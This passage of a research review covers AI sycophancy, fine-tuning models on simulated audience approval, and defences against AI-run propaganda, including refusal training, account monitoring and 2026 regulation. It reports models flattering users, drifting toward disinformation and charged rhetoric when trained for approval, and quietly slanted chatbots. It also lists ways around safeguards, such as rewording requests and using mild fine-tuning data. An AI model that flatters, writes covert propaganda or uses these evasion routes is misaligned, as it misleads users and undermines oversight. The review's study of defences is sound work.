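Cheng's and Rathje's teams both found that people preferred a flattering chatbot to one that criticised or challenged them, and both worried that this would encourage companies to build more flattering chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann instead compared an ordinary chatbot with a more flattering one. People found the more flattering one less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though that difference could be due to chance.

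These results are compatible, since people seem to like a chatbot that is broadly on their side but lose patience with one that agrees with everything. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. The average model was about as sycophantic as their ordinary chatbot, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

A company with a popular chatbot loses customers if the chatbot becomes tiresome, but someone running a short propaganda campaign may need readers only until election day.

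### Training a model on an audience's approval

Users' choices are not the only route to a more flattering model. A developer or operator can also train a model directly on what an audience likes. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what else changes when a model learns to win approval in this way. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: selling products, campaigning for election and posting about the news. The procedure had five steps:

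1. The model read a source text, such as a candidate's biography or a news article, and wrote two messages based on it. Its instructions were to be appealing while staying faithful to the source.
2. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 readers with different personalities. Each reader commented on the two messages and chose one.
3. The researchers fine-tuned the first model on the message that most readers had chosen. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.
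4. The trained model competed with its untrained self on 1,024 new source texts.
5. GPT-4o checked the messages from before and after training for several kinds of harmful content.

The training helped modestly. With the second version, Qwen won 57.5% of its social media contests against the untrained model and Llama won 52.4%. In elections, Qwen won 53.0% and Llama won 54.9%. Qwen barely improved at selling, winning 50.5%, while Llama won 55.9%.

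The next table shows how often the checker flagged a message, again for the second version of the training.

| Task and problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
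| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

The paper's abstract gives relative increases, which sound much more dramatic than the absolute ones. Its best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell from about 80 posts to 57, although its posts also became more popular.

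The summary also combines results from different models. For elections, it pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The vote gain comes from Llama with the second version of the training, while the other two figures come from Qwen with the first. With the second version, Llama produced 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populist rhetoric. Both sales figures come from Llama, but from different versions of the training.

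"Disinformation" has an unusually narrow meaning here because the checker flagged only numbers and statistics that did not appear in the source text. For example, it flagged the trained model's claim that 80 people had died in a bombing because the source article reported at least 78 deaths. It would also flag a correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere, but would miss an invented quotation that contained no number.

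Another reason for caution is that the simulated readers' personalities came from a collection of character descriptions that included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the disillusioned actor from *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou therefore repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city. Populist language and product misrepresentation rose again, by 19% and 18% on average in relative terms. Disinformation in the election task did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

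El and Zou tested only the sales task with real people. They showed pairs of product descriptions to 38 participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. This is close to the 55.9% that the simulated readers had predicted, so the simulation predicted people's preferences for product descriptions well. Nobody has checked whether it predicts votes or social media engagement equally well.

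The most consistent political result is that training increased charged language. In one example, the model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution before training, and afterward described the candidate as opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". This is a kind of flattery, because it implies that readers are on the right side of a fight. But the model learned what most of the 20 readers preferred and wrote a single message for all of them, whereas a sycophantic chatbot adapts to one person.

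A small operator could do this kind of training. Each run took one or two hours on a single data-centre processor, and simulated readers cost far less than real ones. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

### Chatbots with a slant of their own

A chatbot with a fixed political slant agrees with some readers and opposes others, so researchers can use it to compare the influence of agreement and opposition. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports an experiment in which 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from a political stance. The chatbots significantly changed people's attitudes. After reading the conversations, the researchers concluded that moderate, open-minded people were the easiest to convince, while people with more extreme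 views sometimes became more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. They describe this last finding as exploratory, so it needs a larger test.

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people talked to a chatbot before discussing an issue with another person. Those whose chatbot opposed their view changed their opinions more than those whose chatbot reinforced it, but they trusted the chatbot less and thought the conversation was worse. People who talked to the reinforcing chatbot expressed more agreement in the later discussion, as if they had picked up its manner.

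Part of the opposing chatbot's advantage may come from the scale, since someone who supports a policy at 80 out of 100 can rise by only 20 points but can fall by 80. Even so, the result shows that people don't have to like or trust a chatbot for it to change their minds.

A slant can also work without an open argument, as it did when Velez's team had a chatbot quietly favour social media in conversations on a topic the team had chosen.

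### Hardening views or changing them

In the third experiment by Rathje's team, one-sided facts hardened people's views. Hackenburg's team likewise found that the most persuasive models filled their replies with checkable claims. Factual claims seem able to harden a view or change it, and a sycophantic chatbot offers the ones that favour its user's existing view. The validation that comes with them makes the conversation more pleasant.

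Whether flattery helps depends on the operator's aim. An operator who wants to change minds needs a model that argues against what the reader thinks, but a sycophantic model backs down when the reader objects. Flattery is more useful for rousing people who already agree, since it makes them more certain and perhaps a little more extreme. It matters little to an operator who only wants to bury an unwelcome story under thousands of posts.

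Rousing supporters can be valuable even if nobody changes sides. Suppose 400 of a town's 1,000 voters support a party and 60% of them usually vote, giving it 240 votes. If flattery raised their turnout to 65%, the party would gain 20 votes. But none of these experiments measured turnout, donations or attendance at a protest. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Cheng's team asked people to write to the other person in the dispute. Only 50% of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Flattery can therefore change what people write to someone they have wronged, but writing a message is very different from going out to vote.

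A purely sycophantic chatbot would also encourage the other side. In the burglary example, it made both groups of residents surer and left the average unchanged. This would suit an operator who wants a divided town, but not one who wants a particular party to win. To help a party, an operator would have to reach only its supporters, or have the chatbot flatter supporters and argue with everyone else. The second option gives up much of flattery's appeal, because people tend to see a chatbot that disagrees with them as biased.

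Many readers fall between the two camps. Agreeing with someone undecided, like the people in Costello's experiments who half believed a conspiracy theory, can also persuade them. An operator gains most from flattering these readers, who already lean toward the operator's view but haven't made up their minds.

An operator might also hope to flatter people first and persuade them afterwards. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for evidence that validation makes unwelcome information easier to accept, and found none. Flattery might still help by keeping people in the conversation, since the main obstacle to persuading people with a chatbot is that few talk to one about politics for long. Cheng's participants said they were more likely to return to the flattering chatbot, but the alternative had told them they were in the wrong.

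## Which defences work, and against whom?

Refusals and account bans work best against casual users of hosted models. They barely affect a group that runs its own model, but that group still has to reach people, usually through platforms that can find and remove its accounts. A state can pay for new accounts and may own television channels, so defenders can rarely stop its operations, though they can expose them and make them more expensive.

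The pairings in the table are a judgement based on separate experiments and cases.

| Operator | Defence most likely to help | Likely way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Casual user of a hosted model | Refusals, monitoring and bans | Rewording the request or trying another model |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | Checks on the training data and the finished model | Training text too mild to look political |
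| Group running an open-weight model | Detection of its accounts and servers | New accounts with more varied behaviour |
| State | Public exposure, removal of accounts, sanctions | Its own media, or hired contractors |

### Training a model not to write propaganda

In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) tested whether a developer could train a model not to write propaganda. To recognise propaganda in thousands of articles, they first trained a detector on 485 propaganda articles and 359 others. On articles held back for testing, it caught 98% of the propaganda, and 98% of the articles it flagged were propaganda.

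The researchers also trained sentence-level detectors for individual rhetorical techniques. Five matched human readers' judgements well enough to use: name-calling, loaded language, appeals to fear, exaggeration or minimisation, and flag-waving (appeals to national or group feeling). They dropped a sixth, for casting doubt on someone's credibility, because it matched the readers' judgements poorly.

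The researchers then openly asked three models to write propaganda about the central claims of 1,000 news articles. The main detector flagged 99% of the articles by GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3, and 77% of those by Llama 3.1. When the researchers asked for ordinary articles instead, the detector flagged none of GPT-4o's, 14.4% of Llama's and 24.5% of Mistral's.

All three models used more loaded language, exaggeration and flag-waving than human propagandists. GPT-4o appealed to fear four times as often as the human writers and used flag-waving three times as often. But Llama and Mistral called people names much less often than the humans. These counts don't show that the models' articles were more persuasive. In Hackenburg's experiments, the most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which these detectors don't count.

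Jose and colleagues first tried a standing instruction telling GPT-4o to be factual and not to produce propaganda. It made no difference, and the detector still flagged 99% of the articles. They therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on pairs of articles about the same claim, one plain and one propagandistic, using three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses only the plain articles and makes the model more likely to write text like them.
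- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both articles in each pair. It raises the probability of the plain one relative to the propaganda, compared with the model's original probabilities, and needs no separate reward model.
- Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) does both jobs in one round of training. It makes the plain article more likely and adds a penalty that shrinks as the model comes to favour that article over the propaganda.

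ORPO measures this preference as

odds ratio = [p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [q ÷ (1 − q)],

where p is the average probability the model gives to each fragment of the plain article, and q is the same for the propaganda. If both are 0.5, the ratio is 1. If training raises p to 0.6 and lowers q to 0.4, the ratio becomes 1.5 ÷ 0.67, or about 2.25.

The researchers then asked each version for propaganda about 250 new claims.

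| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles flagged as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

Two people also read 50 of the ORPO model's articles without knowing where they came from. One judged that 49 were not propaganda, and the other judged the same of all 50.

This is a large effect, and a user of a hosted model could not undo it. But the final test used a single, undisguised request, so it shows little about a user who asks for the same article under a harmless pretext. The detectors respond mainly to heated rhetoric. A calm article that accurately lists burglaries by immigrants and omits all other burglaries might pass, so the training may partly have taught the model a calmer style. A developer would also have to check that the model could still write a campaign speech or a charity appeal,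 since both use many of the same techniques.

GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the researchers' request outright. GPT-4o complied, although OpenAI also made three of the models that refused. All these models are now old, but the inconsistency matters because a casual user can try another model when one refuses.

### Making a model less sycophantic

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measure sycophancy by asking a model the same question twice, with the user suggesting opposite answers. They call the method counterfactual because it shows what the model would have answered had the user leaned the other way. For yes-or-no questions, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

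S = log₁₀(share of "yes" answers when the user suggests yes ÷ share of "yes" answers when the user suggests no).

If a model answers yes 60% of the time after one suggestion and 30% after the other, S is log₁₀(2), or about 0.3. A score of 0 means the suggestion had no effect, and a negative score means the model tends to contradict the user. The suggestion contains no evidence, so a change in the answer can't be a reasonable response to new facts. The method also doesn't require a correct answer, so it is suitable for political opinions.

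However, the same nine-point rise can give very different scores. A rise from 1% to 10% gives a score of 1, while a rise from 90% to 99% gives only 0.04. A model's score can therefore depend on which answer the researchers choose to count.

Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on personal disputes, comparisons between two answers, and contested debate questions. The models generally followed the user more when the user sounded more certain. Telling the model to consider that something was certainly true had the most consistent effect.

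An instruction not to be sycophantic was unreliable. It made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic, and it led Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to disagree with users more than they otherwise would have. The researchers had more success with ten worked examples that taught the model to go through five steps before answering:

1. Identify what the user is suggesting.
2. Consider what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite.
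3. Reason from general knowledge.
4. Answer as if the user had expressed no view.
5. Weigh both possibilities and give a final answer.

On debate questions where the user sounded certain, this defence reduced Opus's score from 1.40 to 0.02. Opus had been 25 times as likely to say yes when the user suggested it, and was now only about 5% more likely. The defence worked less well on Gemma 3, which still scored 0.37, and it made Haiku even more contrary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still changed its answers when given real evidence, so the method had not simply made it stubborn. The models had to answer in a fixed format, though, and a model that resists suggestion there might still flatter people in a long conversation.

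The experiment by Wang, Zou and Wu is the closest evidence on whether a less sycophantic model is harder to misuse. It linked lower sycophancy to more refusals under social pressure but did not cover propaganda specifically. Bhalla and Gligorić did not test whether lower sycophancy makes misuse harder.

The five steps, like the instruction to be truthful, would do little against an operator, who can leave them out. They are more useful to a developer who wants to stop its own chatbot from flattering the public.

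### Watching customers of hosted models

A refusal depends on the contents of one conversation, whereas a developer can compare everything an account does. One request to rewrite a news story is unremarkable, but hundreds of them in the voices of 15 invented journalists would stand out. Olejnik points out that a developer's security team can limit how much text an account generates, close the account or publicise the whole campaign.

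Monitoring deters casual users most easily because they have little reason to disguise their location or keep opening new accounts. Organised groups do both, and can switch to an open-weight model. Monitoring also produces false alarms, since a novelist or a political consultant may have good reasons to write in many voices. Developers can reduce false alarms by combining their own records with tips from platforms and other developers, which can show whether the text ended up on fake accounts.

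A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model has to hand over the training examples, which the developer can then inspect. OpenAI's service rejected the election data that El and Zou submitted, but accepted the dry economics answers that Graham's team used to shift GPT-4.1's politics on ten other subjects. A filter for openly political text will miss this kind of slant.

Developers could catch more by testing the finished model, asking it the same political questions before and after training. A limit of 0.1 on Graham's scale would have blocked the model trained on slanted economics answers, which moved by about 0.2, and allowed the one trained on balanced answers, which moved by about 0.05. The same limit would also block a think tank that openly wants a model to write in its own voice, so the developer would still have to ask what the model was for.

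### Once the weights are public

Neither of these checks applies to an open-weight model running on an operator's own computer. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training, and some of these safeguards make retraining slower or more expensive. But in general, no known method reliably stops a determined person who has the weights, suitable examples and enough computing power.

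Developers can also leave dangerous material out of pretraining, so there is less for later training to bring back. This is more promising for specialist knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious, than for propaganda, because propaganda consists largely of ordinary political argument, and a model trained without such argument would be useless for much legitimate work.

The propaganda-resistant Llama has the same weakness. Anyone who downloaded it could retrain it, and a few hundred examples are enough to change a model's politics. An operator could also use the original Llama 3.1, which is still available.

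### Finding the accounts

Platforms could run a propaganda detector on every post, but even an accurate one would wrongly flag too many posts. If 10,000 of a million posts were propaganda, a detector that caught 98% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would flag 9,800 posts correctly and 19,800 wrongly. Jose's detectors for propaganda techniques also made errors that would annoy real users, such as labelling a message of gratitude and prayer for "our state" after an earthquake as flag-waving.

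Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, recommend looking for coordination between accounts instead. They are concerned about groups of AI-controlled accounts that remember past conversations, share a goal and adapt to people's reactions. Current detectors look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent, such as those that repeatedly post the same links within minutes of each other. An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to decide which political claims are true.

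However, language models can vary the wording and timing of posts, and genuine protest movements often produce sudden bursts of similar posts. Schroeder and colleagues therefore expect a continuing contest in which detection makes manipulation harder without eliminating it. They suggest testing detectors on simulated social networks so that platforms can prepare for tactics before encountering them.

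Olejnik proposes a different clue, that a machine-run persona may be too consistent. In the experiment with eight invented people, each persona's replies were scored on how strongly they expressed its ideology. Across 180 topics, the standard deviation of a typical persona's scores was only about 6% of their average. A real person might care strongly about taxes and not at all about zoos, so an account with equally strong views on everything could deserve a closer look.

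This is still a hypothesis. The experiment had no human accounts for comparison, and committed activists can be very consistent too. The scoring may also exaggerate the effect. The highest possible score was 4.6, and one far-right persona averaged 4.5 or more in its rebuttals with every model, which left almost no room for variation. A calmer far-right persona varied by about 23%, so an operator may be able to avoid the pattern by choosing a different persona.

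Olejnik also recommends following whole conversations instead of judging single posts. Investigators could look for unusually regular reply times, distinctive phrases that recur weeks apart, and several accounts joining a discussion at almost the same time. They could also ask a suspicious account about personal details it had mentioned earlier, or repeat a challenge in different words. Platforms would need to keep records of reply chains and timing, within the limits of privacy law.

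The servers and software behind the accounts may be the best evidence that they are connected. Olejnik notes that an operator can replace a model in an afternoon but tends to keep the same scheduling software and network connections for longer. These can link accounts whose posts are written in completely different styles.

Removing accounts costs operators little money because new ones are cheap. Operators lose more when they lose their audience, so early removal helps most if it stops accounts from building a following.

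### The rules in late 2026

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its code of practice for general-purpose models helps developers comply with the EU Artificial Intelligence Act. The code names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, loss of control over a model, and large-scale cyberattacks. The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

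Developers who sign the code agree to test how well their safeguards withstand attack, including attempts to fine-tune them away. In most cases they must also let qualified outsiders evaluate the model. European Partnership for Democracy (2025) wanted the EU to name specific threats to elections, such as fake messages that discourage people from voting.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the AI Act's code, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the manipulation rules, and Meta did not sign. Although the code is voluntary, Meta must still meet the Act's obligations and show in some other way that it complies.

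The European Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, explains that the Commission can demand documents, get access to a model for testing and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million.

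Other rules that took effect on the same day require chatbots to tell people they are talking to a machine, and require AI-generated content to carry machine-readable marks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) presents these as measures against deception. They should help with companies that want to obey the law, but a covert operator has good reason to ignore them. The manipulation rules cover only the most advanced models, so they probably don't apply to the small models that stayed in character throughout Olejnik's experiment.

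Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its policy on severe risks in September 2025. The policy sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could create a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the version published in April, sets these levels for three kinds of misuse, including manipulation. It also introduced lower levels meant to catch significant risks earlier, but not for manipulation.

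King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, calls the manipulation level exploratory and says it covers direct conversations between people and AI. A model that wrote thousands of articles for fake news sites might never reach it. King also reports nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India, in which success at manipulating people in one area did not predict success in another. A reassuring result on investments or food supplements is therefore weak evidence about elections.

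The framework also lets Google DeepMind consider other available models, so it may conclude that releasing its own model adds little risk if a rival's is equally capable and has few safeguards. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also criticises the policy for relying on the company's judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

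OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to assess severe risks from its models. It said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules, including limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. This is a reasonable way to deal with operators who use ChatGPT to write posts, but usage rules don't measure how persuasive a new model is before its release. However, OpenAI has signed the EU code, which commits it to assessing harmful manipulation.

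The United States has no comprehensive law on AI-run influence operations, according to *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*, an August 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to issue binding rules on AI-generated campaign material, saying only that existing rules against misrepresentation apply whatever technology a campaign uses. Those rules cover candidates and their agents, but not foreign governments or private firms that run fake accounts from abroad.

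The Justice Department can act against foreign operations using laws on sanctions, money laundering and foreign agents, and in July 2024 it disrupted a Russian network of fake American accounts on X. But it has to build each case separately, usually after the accounts are active. Some states, including California, require automated accounts to identify themselves. In January 2026 the department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, which puts these rules at risk too.

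A broader federal law would face a constitutional obstacle because the First Amendment strongly protects anonymous political speech. Congress could more easily require platforms to open their data to researchers than forbid a style of political writing. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers this access.

### Restricting models or disrupting distribution

People who want to restrict models argue that acting before the propaganda exists is better. A developer can later withdraw a hosted model or add safeguards to it, but cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. Schroeder and colleagues want leading developers to submit their models to standard tests of persuasive power, which would at least show what a release might make possible.

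Olejnik replies that restrictions come too late for this kind of misuse, because small models that can hold a political persona are already public and an operator who loses one can switch to another. Hackenburg's experiments weaken one possible answer from supporters of restrictions, that future models may be far more persuasive than today's. Extra computing power in pretraining made models only modestly more persuasive, and a small model could match a much larger one with the help of a scoring model. Withholding the strongest models would therefore reduce most operators' ability to persuade by less than the size of those models suggests.

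The argument for disrupting distribution is that most propaganda fails because few people see it. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on Russia's Twitter campaign around the 2016 American election, which found that 1% of users saw 70% of the content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Removing accounts works no matter which model or person wrote the posts. Schroeder and colleagues also propose undermining the business of selling influence by denying advertising revenue to manipulative content, ignoring fake engagement when ranking posts, and publishing audited figures on automated traffic.

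Sceptics can reply that these defences depend on platforms and politicians with little reason to cooperate. Platforms may earn more when fake accounts make them look busier, and politicians are among the most prolific sources of misleading claims. A government could also use a law against coordinated accounts to silence a real protest movement. Schroeder and colleagues accept these dangers and propose independent audits and financial penalties, such as exclusion from app stores. They also note that requiring everyone to prove their identity would deter some fake accounts but endanger dissidents who need to stay anonymous.

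The case for disruption is stronger for the campaigns exposed so far, because nearly all of them depended on accounts, websites or broadcasters that outsiders could see. Disruption is much weaker against a state that broadcasts on its own channels, because other governments can do little beyond imposing sanctions and telling the audience who is behind the broadcasts.

Removing fake accounts and comparing public posts don't work if a company quietly slants a popular chatbot, because there are no fake accounts or public posts involved. Outside researchers can ask the chatbot the same political questions, but a slant that appears only with certain users would be hard to find that way. To detect it, regulators would need access to the model and its instructions.
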